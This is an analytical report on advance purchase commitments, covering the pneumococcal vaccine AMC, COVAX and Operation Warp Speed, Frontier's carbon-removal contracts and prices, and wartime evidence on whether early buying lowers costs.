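The programme's first stated aim was to speed up development of suitable vaccines. Pfizer's and GSK's vaccines were almost finished when it began, so the only test was whether other companies would develop theirs faster. The final evaluators asked five manufacturers, and all said the AMC had not noticeably accelerated their research.

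The promise of future sales could not remove two obstacles for new suppliers, long clinical trials and patent disputes. One new supplier entered the programme in 2020, five years later than planned. This was the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, whose clinical trials alone took eight or nine years. Another developer, SK Chemicals, gave up after losing a patent case to Pfizer.

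The Serum Institute also received push funding through a Gates Foundation grant to develop the vaccine, under a confidential agreement to supply a set volume to poor countries at a set price. It is therefore impossible to say how much the AMC contributed to the third vaccine or to its low price.

This is weak evidence against pull funding for research in general. The donors chose a vaccine that was already close to completion, so the programme never tested whether a large reward could start research that nobody was doing. Boston Consulting Group made the same point, but also concluded that early and technically difficult products probably need several kinds of funding together.

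The AMC had more effect on packaging. Pfizer and GSK both developed four-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and cost less per dose. To do this, the companies had to add a preservative, retest the vaccine's stability and seek new approvals. One of them told the final evaluators that it would not have made the investment without the AMC.

In 2024 poor countries could buy Pfizer's vaccine for $3.30 a dose in single-dose vials or $2.75 in four-dose vials. This 17% saving gives some idea of what the new vials were worth.

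### What happened to the price

The price fell slowly while there were two suppliers, and faster after a third entered the market. The table shows the lowest price per dose for the countries in the programme, excluding the top-up. The 2024 figures come from UNICEF's list of contract prices, *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024).

| Supplier | 2010 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $3.50 | $2.90 | $2.75 |
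| GSK | $3.50 | $3.05 | $2.90 |
| Serum Institute | Not yet on the market | $2.00 | $1.50 |

*Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement from Secure PCV, a group that promotes pneumococcal vaccination, gave the Serum Institute's price as $1.55 a dose. At that price, the vaccine for a three-dose course costs $4.65, down from $10.50 when the programme began.

The subsidy itself gave companies little reason to cut prices. The Serum Institute's contract was for 100 million doses over ten years, or 10 million a year, which earned it 5% of the fund, or $75 million. The fund topped up the price of each early dose to $7.00. At a tail price of $2.00, the top-up was $5.00 and the company's share ran out after 15 million doses. At $3.50, it would have run out after about 21 million. The company would have received the same $75 million at either price, only a little sooner at the lower one, but over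 100 million doses the lower price reduced its revenue from ordinary sales by $150 million.

A company might still cut its price to win orders from its rivals. The programme depended on the third supplier for this competition, and had expected that supplier in 2015. The final evaluators suggested that future programmes design the subsidy to encourage price competition, and check how it would work if a new supplier came late or not at all.

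Even now, few countries buy the cheapest vaccine. Secure PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) counts nine low- and middle-income countries, including India and Kenya. One likely reason is that Gavi pays most of the bill. A country that pays a fixed $0.20 a dose saves nothing by switching to a cheaper brand and would have to retrain its health workers.

Some countries outside the programme have also benefited. Middle-income countries that buy through UNICEF could get the Serum Institute's vaccine for $2.90 to $4.00 a dose in 2024, while Pfizer's cost them about $15 to $25. The AMC's price cap never covered these countries, so the lower price came from the new competitor.

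A buyer can also bring down a vaccine's price without an AMC. The R21 malaria vaccine reached the market without the kind of commitment that Kremer had proposed. In November 2025, UNICEF and the Serum Institute agreed to cut its price from $3.90 to $2.99 a dose, with financial backing from Gavi (Ravelo 2025, *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose*). The new price was due to take effect around the end of 2026.

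The four doses of malaria vaccine that a child needs will cost $11.96 in total, according to Arab News' *Gavi, UNICEF sign deal to cut malaria vaccine price* (2025). Gavi expects to save $90 million, which GDN Online reports could buy 30 million more doses over five years. The vaccine already existed and the buyer was large, so there was less need to promise anything before the research began.

### Whose lives did the commitment save?

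Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives in the programme's first decade. The final evaluation gives a similar estimate of 752,000 over 11 years. Gavi had decided in 2006, before the AMC existed, to offer the vaccine, so many of the children it saved would probably have received it anyway. The AMC's own effect is limited to children who got the vaccine, or got it sooner, because of the AMC.

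To estimate that number, evaluators had to infer what would have happened without the programme, so they looked at how quickly other vaccines spread through the same countries.

Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided its coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. Suppose that in some year this ratio was 0.9 for pneumococcal vaccine and 0.4 for rotavirus vaccine, and that world coverage of pneumococcal vaccine was 40%. The gap would be half of 40%, or 20% of infants in Gavi countries. Adding up the real gaps, they found that 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, with a loss of more than 12 million years of healthy life.

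The final evaluators put the slower coverage rates into a model of pneumococcal disease. If coverage of pneumococcal vaccine had grown at the pace of Hib vaccine, it would have saved 346,000 lives instead of 752,000. At the pace of rotavirus vaccine, it would have saved 288,000.

The AMC cannot be credited with all of that difference. The donors chose pneumococcus partly because it killed so many children and because good vaccines were nearly ready, both of which are reasons to expect fast uptake even without a subsidy. The World Health Organization had recommended the vaccine in 2007, and an earlier campaign had spent years persuading governments that the disease mattered. Rotavirus vaccine also had supply problems, which made pneumococcal vaccine the obvious next choice for some countries.

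The evaluators looked closely at seven countries and found that officials there barely knew about the AMC. The countries had introduced the vaccine because of the number of deaths, encouragement from Gavi and the doses available at the time. The AMC probably helped make those doses available. Gavi had assumed that countries would respond to the promise of stable long-term prices, but the evaluators found no sign that they did.

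Timing is the best evidence in the programme's favour. The new vaccines reached Gavi countries one year after their first approval elsewhere, compared with an average of seven years for comparable vaccines. More than half of the 73 countries introduced the vaccine within four years, compared with seven years for Hib vaccine and eight for rotavirus. These gaps are large enough that the AMC probably explains part of the difference, though nobody knows how much.

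Boston Consulting Group declined to calculate a return on the $1.5 billion because too many other things had affected the results. The fund paid out about $1.31 billion in subsidies. By a rough calculation, that is about $3,200 for each life saved if the AMC was responsible for the whole gap between pneumococcal and Hib vaccine, or $32,000 if it was responsible for a tenth of the gap. Neither figure includes the ordinary price of the extra doses or the cost of delivering them.

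Kremer and colleagues reasonably argue that the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine was very cost-effective. At the programme's initial prices, it saved a year of healthy life for about $83.

### Did the donors pay too much?

MSF objects most strongly to who received the money. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the original pledge, while the Serum Institute received 5%. The Serum Institute's executive director, who had attended the planning meetings, had predicted that large drug companies would take nearly everything.

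MSF also argues that $3.50 was too high. The companies did not disclose their costs, and the people who set the price lacked the information and expertise to bargain well. MSF thinks a lower price would still have persuaded the companies to take part. It wants future programmes to require suppliers to provide cost data and share their technology with manufacturers in developing countries.

The economists reply that the right test is the lowest price at which a company will take part, not production cost. That price can be well above the cost of making a dose, because the company may need to recover the cost of its factory or may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. Poorer countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US government paid $137. Those prices show why a company might worry about discounts, but they are weak evidence of the lowest price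 it would have accepted from Gavi.

Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Both stayed in the programme when the price fell to $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. They defend the higher price on the grounds that the donors could not have known this in advance and could not risk a refusal.

In their comparison of $3.50 with $2.00 a dose, each dose saves an average of 0.063 years of healthy life. If donors could save a healthy year elsewhere for every $500, the $1.50 saved by paying the lower price would buy 0.003 of a year. If the companies refused to supply at that price, the donors would lose the 0.063 years but could spend the $3.50 elsewhere, for a net loss of about 0.056. That loss is almost 19 times as large as the gain from the lower price, so the lower price is a mistake if it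 carries more than about a 5% risk of refusal.

The 4% threshold that Kremer and colleagues quote comes from a calculation of this kind, but the exact number means little. They say it applies when the alternative just meets the World Health Organization's standard for a highly cost-effective programme, but their appendix gives 1.5% for that standard. Thresholds in the appendix range from 0.5% to 25%, depending on how much good the donors could do elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that a refusal leaves countries with no vaccine at all. If one company had refused and the other had stayed, the loss would have been smaller.

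The argument supports paying generously when costs are uncertain, but it doesn't justify leaving them uncertain. The better cost data that MSF demands would let a donor offer less without taking a larger risk, if companies were willing to supply it.

A similar calculation suggests that the programme charged countries too much. Dropping the $0.20 copayment would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of vaccinated children by 5%, even if donors could have saved a healthy year elsewhere for only $150. India alone could have raised the number by 53%, but it didn't introduce the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that a 9% chance of bringing India in fully would have justified making the vaccine free to every country. This would have removed the market test, but the test was hardly necessary for a target that was already close.

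Countries faced barriers besides price. Gavi excluded countries where fewer than 70% of children had received the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This kept Chad and South Sudan out until Gavi dropped the rule in 2020, and both introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in 2024. Secure PCV reports that India, which now uses the Serum Institute's vaccine, reached 97% of its infants in 2025. Worldwide coverage that year was 71%.

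### Promises to buy in a pandemic

The pneumococcal programme took three years to go from pledges to a first tender. In 2020, governments made much larger promises within months. The US programme Operation Warp Speed, which began that May, combined push and pull funding. It spent billions of dollars on trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. To spread the risk, it backed six vaccines that used three technologies.

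Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received federal money for development and an order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme and relied on its all-or-nothing order, although its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. US regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, one week apart.

Pfizer could fund its own trials and factories and wait to be paid, while a small company like Moderna would have struggled to do so. A promise to buy may therefore be enough for a large company, while a smaller one also needs money up front. This comparison covers only two companies, however, and generous funding did not guarantee speed. Novavax won a $1.6 billion contract in July 2020, but US regulators did not authorise its vaccine until two years later.

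It is also hard to know how much time Operation Warp Speed saved. Every rich country wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, so companies could expect large sales without a purchase commitment. Moderna had started its first human trial two months before the programme began. The programme's clearest contribution was to pay for production during trials, so that doses were ready when regulators approved the vaccines.

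Poorer countries relied on COVAX, an international scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines. Gavi set up the COVAX AMC in June 2020 to pay for doses for 92 of them, and the donors to the pneumococcal programme later put part of their leftover money into it. Despite the AMC name, COVAX made separate deals with each manufacturer. According to Gavi's final pneumococcal evaluation, the earlier programme had instead offered the same terms to any company with a suitable vaccine. The World Health Organization also decided which vaccines each country would get, so there was no market test.

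COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Richer countries had signed contracts with the same manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, and they had first claim on many of the early doses. COVAX also depended heavily on the Serum Institute. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government restricted exports, and the company did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but the doses often came at short notice and close to their expiry date.

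More doses alone would not have been enough, because countries also had to get them to people. Gavi's evaluation of COVAX concluded that fair access requires action within countries as well as between them.

By 2021, vaccine makers already had more buyers than they could serve, so they didn't need a guarantee of demand. COVAX needed cash early enough to reserve production before richer buyers did, and it needed suppliers with factories in several countries so that one government's export ban could not stop most of its supply.

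## Contract and delivery records in carbon removal

By October 2026, members of the buyers' group Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million to remove 1,835,427 tons of carbon dioxide, according to Frontier's *Progress* dashboard. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the contracted amount. These records include no estimate of what would have happened without Frontier, whereas the evaluators of the vaccine program tried to make one for that program.

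### How Frontier chooses and pays suppliers

Member companies pledge the money, and Frontier's staff broker each contract, according to Axios' *Carbon removal group boosts spending, adds Anthropic* (2026). Frontier's *Apply* page describes two tracks. An early-stage company with good laboratory results can get a research grant or a prepurchase, worth roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million. To win an offtake agreement, a company must have tested its method in real conditions and be able to deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years. It should also be ready to commit to a price for several years.

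On either track, Frontier buys only from companies whose method could store carbon for more than 1,000 years. The method must also have a path to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year.

Some prepurchases have led to offtakes. In 2023, Frontier's buyers prepurchased 275 tons from Phlair, which was developing machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air and had only a laboratory system. Phlair then built an outdoor pilot, and Frontier (2025) announced an offtake for 47,000 tons. Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste underground, had delivered all 1,666 tons of its prepurchase when it won an offtake for 152,480 tons, as Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep* reports.

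Frontier's first offtake agreement was with Charm Industrial, which heats crop waste until it turns into oil and pumps the oil underground. The contract requires Charm to meet several milestones before its first delivery, including equipment targets and a plan for monitoring the injection site. A group of 50 outside scientists and technical experts helps Frontier's staff review candidates for these agreements, according to Frontier (2023).

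Unlike the pneumococcal AMC, Frontier doesn't guarantee a purchase even to a company that meets all its criteria. It also considers whether the team can deliver, whether the deal would add variety to the portfolio, and whether the money would make a difference to the supplier and the wider field.

This discretion lets Frontier turn down a method that meets the written criteria but looks like a dead end. It also lets Frontier see a detailed cost model, which the vaccine donors lacked, before agreeing a price.

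But a start-up can't show Frontier's criteria to a bank as proof of future sales. It has to pay for a pilot first and then negotiate with a buyer that knows the money is already spent, which is the hold-up problem again. The essay *Frontier as CDR market steward* argues that Frontier is best understood as a powerful market player, because a dominant early buyer has so much leverage over suppliers. Microsoft has since become a far larger buyer, which limits that leverage, but Frontier's members are almost the only customers for some methods.

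### Slow deliveries

Most of the contracts run until 2030, and some suppliers don't owe anything yet, so a delivery rate of 5% doesn't mean that the other 95% of purchases have failed. Arbor is building a plant in Louisiana that will make electricity from waste wood and store the carbon, and Frontier (2025) expects the plant's first tons in 2028. CO280, which will capture carbon dioxide at pulp and paper mills, also starts in 2028 under a deal that Frontier (2024) announced.

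In a January letter, Frontier (2026) told its buyers that many suppliers had faced delays in 2025 or delivered less than their contracts required. Registries were slow to verify tons, equipment performed worse as companies scaled it up, and storage sites took a long time to open. Hannah Bebbington, Frontier's head of deployment, told Latitude Media that Frontier had expected a bumpy year and that some of its technologies would fail.

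Suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and Frontier forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. That forecast looks realistic, since suppliers have delivered 63,800 tons since November 2025. But to fulfil their contracts, they would have to deliver more than 400,000 tons a year until the end of 2030, about eight times the 2026 forecast.

In 2025 they began building plants that could remove 1.4 million tons a year, which would be more than enough. A single heating plant in Stockholm, with a planned capacity of 800,000 tons, appears to account for over half of this. Its owner, Stockholm Exergi, was also bidding for a Swedish government subsidy when Frontier (2024) announced a $48.6 million deal with the company.

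Late deliveries cost the buyers little, because they pay for offtakes only on delivery. At the average contract price, the tons delivered so far are worth about $34 million. Some start-ups have closed without removing any carbon, according to American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026).

Suppliers are also short of cash. Like Moderna in 2020, they need money before they have anything to deliver. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026), a report from the market data company CDR.fyi, found that more than 70% of suppliers seeking finance needed it within three to six months. Around 70% prioritized grants and subsidies.

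### What the prices can show

The average price is about $370 a ton ($679 million for 1,835,427 tons). Contracts added since November 2025 average about $415 a ton ($101 million for 243,300 tons), but this higher average does not by itself show that carbon removal is getting more expensive.

Three offtakes account for nearly all of the recent figure. Frontier (2025) announced one with NULIFE GreenTech, which turns wet waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, for about $362 a ton. The German company Reverion, which makes electricity from biogas and stores the carbon, will receive about $427 a ton, based on the totals in National Sustainability News' *Frontier to pay Reverion $41m for carbon removal*. The terms reported in Gulam's (2026) *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* work out at about $559 a ton for 44.01, which turns carbon dioxide into rock underground.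 The average therefore depends on which of these very different companies happened to sign.

The average price per ton can rise while every supplier's price falls. Suppose a group buys 100,000 tons at $200 a ton and 50,000 tons at $800, for an average of $400. The next year both suppliers charge 10% less, but the group buys 50,000 tons from the cheaper supplier and 100,000 from the more expensive one. The average rises to $540.

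Frontier's individual deals vary at least as much as the prices in this example. The table also includes Planetary's seawater project, which Frontier (2025) announced, and two others, with terms from Frontier's *Charm Industrial* page and an announcement by the air capture company Heirloom. The long-run estimates are the ranges Frontier published in June 2026 for each method at very large scale.

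| Supplier | Method | Contract | Price per ton | Frontier's long-run estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirloom | Direct air capture | $26.6M for 26,900 tons | $989 | $200–$300 | Heirloom |
| Phlair | Direct air capture | $30.6M for 47,000 tons | $651 | $200–$300 | Frontier |
| 44.01 | Mineralisation underground | $11.7M for 20,932 tons | $559 | None given | Gulam |
| Charm Industrial | Oil from crop waste | $52.9M for 112,003 tons | $472 | $60–$200 | Frontier |
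| CREW Carbon | Minerals added to wastewater | $32.1M for 71,878 tons | $447 | None given | Frontier |
| Reverion | Electricity from biogas | $41M for 96,000 tons | $427 | $60–$200 | National Sustainability News |
| Vaulted Deep | Injection of organic waste | $58.3M for 152,480 tons | $382 | $60–$200 | Bioenergy News |
| NULIFE | Oil from wet waste | $44.2M for 122,000 tons | $362 | $60–$200 | Frontier |
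| Arbor | Electricity from waste wood | $41M for 116,000 tons | $353 | $60–$200 | Frontier |
| Planetary | Minerals added to seawater | $31.3M for 115,211 tons | $272 | $70–$200 | Frontier |
| CO280 | Capture at pulp and paper mills | $48.0M for 224,500 tons | $214 | $60–$200 | Frontier |

Phlair and Heirloom both do direct air capture, and Phlair's price is a third lower. The gap isn't evidence that either company's costs have fallen, because they use different processes and will build different plants. A price can also differ from the cost of removal. Arbor will sell electricity as well as carbon removal, and a government subsidy would let Exergi charge Frontier's buyers less without making its plant any cheaper to build.

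The Charm contract comes closer to a test because it covers one supplier over time. The price must fall by at least 37% between 2024 and 2030, and could fall by 75% if Charm expands as planned and governments offer more support. Heirloom's and Vaulted Deep's contracts also give buyers the option to buy more tons from later projects at lower prices. However, a supplier could honor these prices at a loss, so researchers would need records of actual costs to estimate a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles.

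Prices across the wider market don't show a general decline either. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) compares average contract prices for ten methods in 2024 and 2025. Seven rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Direct air capture rose from $315 to $593 a ton, and bioenergy with carbon capture from $245 to $364. Few buyers disclose what they pay, so one large deal can change an average a lot.

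The price of adding alkaline minerals to water, one of the two that fell, dropped 38%, from $451 a ton in 2024 to $279 in 2025. The tonnage in Planetary's contract, priced at $272 a ton, was equal to 98% of all the tons contracted for that method in 2025. CREW's contract, at $447 a ton, probably made up about half of the 2024 total. Planetary treats seawater and CREW treats wastewater, so the drop may only reflect Frontier's buyers signing with a different kind of supplier.

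Frontier's long-run cost estimates have become less optimistic. In January 2026 it saw a path to less than $80 a ton for surficial mineralisation, grinding up alkaline rock and leaving it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide. By June its range was $80 to $120. Its range for minerals in seawater rose from $50 to $160 in August 2025 to $70 to $200 in June 2026. Its estimate for direct air capture starts at $200, twice the limit in its purchase criteria. These revisions are useful, and Frontier attributes much of what it has learnt to real projects. But the estimates are forecasts, so they can't confirm that buying has lowered costs.

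### Measuring a ton

Carbon removal buyers have to rely on measurement because they never take delivery of anything, whereas vaccine buyers can count the doses. Direct air capture is straightforward to measure because the machines collect the carbon dioxide before it goes underground. It is much harder to measure removal from enhanced rock weathering, in which farmers spread crushed rock on fields to absorb carbon dioxide, or from adding minerals to the sea.

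Planetary reduces the uncertainty by dissolving its minerals before releasing them, so nobody has to guess when and where they dissolve. It then uses sensors and computer models to estimate how much carbon dioxide the sea absorbs. Its contract requires it to publish data, which helps rivals and critics as well as Frontier. CREW avoids some of the uncertainty by measuring what enters and leaves the treatment plant. Where doubt remains, Frontier expects suppliers to offer fewer tons for sale than they think they have removed.

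Frontier says that no outside registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal technologies in 2022, and that registries have since verified deliveries for all the main methods. Frontier has certainly helped by requiring suppliers to work with registries and by publishing its own rules on matters such as where biomass comes from. But the registries also had other customers. US projects certified by the two large registries Puro.earth and Isometric removed 850,000 tons between 2022 and mid-2026, according to Biochar Today's *CDR.fyi market analysis reveals biochar predominance in labeled United States carbon disposals*. Most of this came from biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste, which Frontier doesn't buy.

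A certificate shows that a supplier followed the protocol, but the protocol may be wrong. Johnstone and colleagues find few independent scientific assessments of how the newer methods perform in practice, and significant uncertainty, particularly about rock weathering and seawater treatment.

Frontier expects some of the methods that are hard to measure to be cheap. It estimates that rock weathering could eventually cost as little as $75 a ton, while direct air capture, which is easier to measure, is unlikely to cost less than $200. A funder that insisted on easy measurement would therefore spend its money on one of the most expensive methods. Frontier is instead helping to improve the measurements, but its buyers may pay for some tons that were never removed.

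### How much of the growth is Frontier's doing?

According to Frontier, about a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022, and hundreds are now. More than 350 new corporate buyers have purchased a total of almost 4 million tons. Frontier's members were the first to sign an offtake agreement with five of the seven companies that won one in 2025.

The market grew while Frontier was buying, but a lot else happened in those years. The XPRIZE Foundation ran a carbon removal prize, several governments passed supportive laws, and Microsoft became the dominant buyer. By April 2026 Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all disclosed purchases of long-lasting carbon removal, according to Rink. Frontier's share was between 4% and 5%. It's hard to credit Frontier with the market's overall growth when its share was so small, unless its purchases persuaded Microsoft to buy.

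Delivery records support the same conclusion. Buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members had contracted only 17% of the tons but received 90% of those delivered. The comparison is a little unfair to Frontier, which looks for methods that may take years to develop. Biochar, which made up 80% of deliveries in 2025, was ready to sell and cost about $136 a ton, though its suppliers did grow without Frontier.

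Frontier's influence is more plausible where there are few other buyers. Its contract with Planetary accounted for almost all 2025 sales of carbon removal by adding minerals to water. Another buyer might have taken Frontier's place, but no other buyer had signed a deal of that size.

Outside assessments are inconclusive. *Closing the Carbon Removal Gap*, by Jensen and Bressendorf-Jakobsen, relies on interviews to study how Frontier addresses the obstacles to carbon removal. Giving Green, a charity evaluator, recommends Frontier to businesses in its *Frontier Recommendation*, but is unsure whether Frontier is as cost-effective as its top-rated nonprofits.

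The contract record can show that a company delivered, what it charged and who its first customer was, but not whether it would have found another customer without Frontier. Finding that out requires a comparison with similar companies that Frontier's members didn't buy from. Frontier has vetted more than 500 companies, and its members have bought from 53, according to Trellis, so the rest may include a suitable comparison group. Researchers could compare companies that narrowly won a contract with those that narrowly missed one, and see which raised more money, built more plants and stayed in business.

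### Who buys when the commitment ends?

Carbon removal has no long-term buyer, as pneumococcal vaccine had in Gavi. Countries benefit directly from vaccinating their children, but a company that pays to remove a ton of carbon gets little beyond the right to claim the removal. Most demand therefore depends on voluntary climate targets, which companies can drop.

E&E News' *Tech companies driving CO2 removal are in financial free fall* pointed out the danger early, after four of Frontier's founders had lost more than $1.5 trillion in market value within a year. One of the four, Meta, has since left the group. The earlier pledges also seem to have shrunk, probably because Meta left. Frontier announced in 2023 that pledges had passed $1 billion, but the 2026 total of $1.8 billion includes $915 million of new money, which leaves about $0.9 billion from before. Frontier's suppliers would be safer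 with a guarantee like the one the World Bank gave the vaccine fund.

Microsoft's retreat is a much bigger problem for the market. The company told some suppliers in 2026 that it was pausing purchases, and suggested it might already have bought enough to meet its climate target, according to CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026). Loupia's *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (2026) reports that by August the company had cut its purchases by 80% from a year earlier.

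Frontier's buying has slowed too. Its members contracted $264 million in 2025. Reverion and NULIFE signed late that year, so new contracts in the first ten months of 2026 appear to total only about $16 million, based on the dashboard. Frontier may be saving money for larger deals.

Frontier announced the extra $915 million in June 2026. Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic are taking part, but Frontier has not disclosed how much each will pay. Most of the money will go to 10 to 15 projects under contracts lasting eight to ten years, with some running until 2040. If all the money went to these projects, they would receive an average of $61 million to $92 million each, more than any earlier offtake. Frontier will also keep making small purchases and research grants for new ideas.

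Frontier began with a different strategy. In 2022 Bebbington told Devex that it "doesn't pick a horse". It now plans to buy a large share of what each of a few companies can produce. Bigger and longer contracts should make it easier for a supplier to finance a full-size plant, but if one of the chosen methods turns out to be a mistake, Frontier will lose more time and have fewer alternatives.

Frontier now requires every new deal to have a clear path to long-term demand, so it will favour places where governments have passed supportive policies or are likely to. Public demand could then take over when Frontier's contracts expire. Frontier thinks this demand will have to reach billions of dollars a year by the mid-2030s and hundreds of billions by 2050. Its own new money would come to about $65 million a year if spread evenly until 2040.

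Canada has started buying carbon removal, and the EU is considering whether to admit permanent removals to its emissions market. But Rink expects policy to be too narrow and too slow to replace Microsoft's purchases in the next few years. Johnstone and colleagues also doubt that the international schemes for trading carbon credits will help much, because their prices are too low for most removal companies.

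The new rule should help Frontier avoid building up suppliers that collapse when its contracts end. It will also make Frontier's own contribution harder to identify, because a project that a government is likely to support might have gone ahead without Frontier.

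## Studies of whether early buying lowers costs

Frontier expects carbon removal to get cheaper as its suppliers build more, though prices so far don't confirm it. This expectation builds on a 1936 argument by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls steadily as a plant builds more of them. Researchers have found the same pattern in many other products, but they disagree about how much of the fall in cost the extra production causes. If it causes little, a funder who buys early pays a high price for cost reductions that would mostly have happened anyway.

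### The experience curve

Economists call Wright's pattern the experience curve. If manufacturers have made Q units in all, the next unit costs

C(Q) = C1·Q^(−b),

where C1 is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

At that rate, the cost falls to 80% of its starting level after one doubling of total production, 64% after two and 51% after three. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, so total production has to reach 8.6 times its starting level.

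Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a safety device, the next one costs $100 to make, and customers will pay only $50. Somebody has to buy about 7,600 more to bring the cost down to $50. Those units cost about $488,000 to make, or $64 each on average. Customers pay $381,000 of this and the funder pays the other $107,000. After that, the device can sell without a subsidy.

The funder's cost grows with the number of units already made. If manufacturers had already made a million, halving the unit cost would take another 7.6 million units and $107 million from the funder. A lower learning rate also raises the funder's cost. At 10%, halving the unit cost takes 6.6 doublings of cumulative production, and the funder who started from 1,000 units pays about $790,000 instead of $107,000.

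### Cheaper because it sells, or selling because it is cheaper?

Researchers usually estimate a learning rate by plotting cost against total production on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain why that slope can mislead. Production lowers costs, but falling costs also raise production because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to the product's own sales, such as cheaper parts or discoveries in another industry.

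They illustrate the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Cost falls at a rate a with the passage of time, whatever happens to production. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by ε percent, and at a constant price sales would grow at a rate d. If production grows steadily, a researcher who looks only at cost and total production will measure an exponent of

(a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

instead of the true b.

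Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Cost still falls by 10% a year for other reasons, each 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, and sales would have grown by 10% a year at a constant price. Sales then grow by roughly 30% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.10/0.30, or one third. This corresponds to a plausible-looking learning rate of 21%, even though early buying can't make the product cheaper.

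Including time in the calculation as a separate cause seldom solves this problem with ordinary sales data. Sales of a successful product tend to grow at a fairly steady rate, so the logarithm of total production rises almost in a straight line with time, and researchers can't statistically separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time.

### What the war factories showed

American arms production in the Second World War is a better test, because the fighting determined how much the government bought. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose and fell abruptly instead of changing steadily over time. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour used per car fell throughout. High monthly output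 can't explain why it kept falling after production was cut, but either experience or the passage of time could.

Lafond and his co-authors assembled three sets of records, including figures from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. They measured how much faster costs fell when total production grew faster, and attributed the decline that didn't depend on production growth to the passage of time. The learning rates below are calculated from the exponents they report.

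| Records | Coverage | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes that experience and time each account for roughly half of the fall in costs, as does the 2020 version.

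The split between experience and time is rough. The labour records give the most stable estimates, but they come mostly from aircraft plants and leave out the cost of machinery. An earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that investment in equipment explained most of what had looked like workers learning on the job. This matters less to a funder than to a historian, since machines bought to fill orders are still a result of the orders. The contract prices are weaker evidence. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, they no longer found an effect of experience, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Different assumptions about pre-war production could raise the share due to time to about 70%.

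War contracts also differed from those a funder would sign today, because the government renegotiated them afterwards to leave a "fair profit", typically 5% to 13%. Firms therefore had little reason to cut costs beyond the hope of more orders. Firms that keep their savings might learn faster. But wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn.

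Even so, this is the best available evidence that buying more of something can make it cheaper. It also suggests that published learning rates may overstate the effect of buying. If half of an apparent 20% learning rate is due to time, the true rate is about 11%, close to the rate at which the funder in the example paid $790,000. The funder could also wait for costs to fall over time, so early buying makes most sense when delay would be harmful.

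### Why some products get cheaper faster

Learning rates varied a lot between the wartime products. Prices rose for the War Department's quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, and the researchers left it out of their main estimate. Manufacturers had been making clothes on a large scale long before the war, so they had little left to learn from making a few million more uniforms.

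The complexity of a product also matters. In one explanation that Lafond and colleagues discuss, engineers improve a product by trial and error, one part at a time. When changing one part forces changes to many others, fewer experiments succeed. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) contrasts nuclear reactors with semiconductors, which take very different amounts of time and experience to produce.

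Small products also have an advantage because their makers can double total output more times. A firm that goes from one unit to 1,000 has doubled its output about ten times, while a builder of large custom plants that goes from one plant to ten has doubled it only 3.3 times and may have needed twenty years to do so. Even if both cut costs by 20% with each doubling, the small product's cost falls by 89% and the plant's by 52%. The plant builder probably also learns more slowly, since each site is different and the people who built the last plant may have left.

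Wartime records show that the rate of cost reduction differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management matters. In the chemical industry, cost followed experience most closely for products whose makers had done research to improve the process. A purchase order may therefore lower costs more if it leaves the supplier with the money and motive to do that research.

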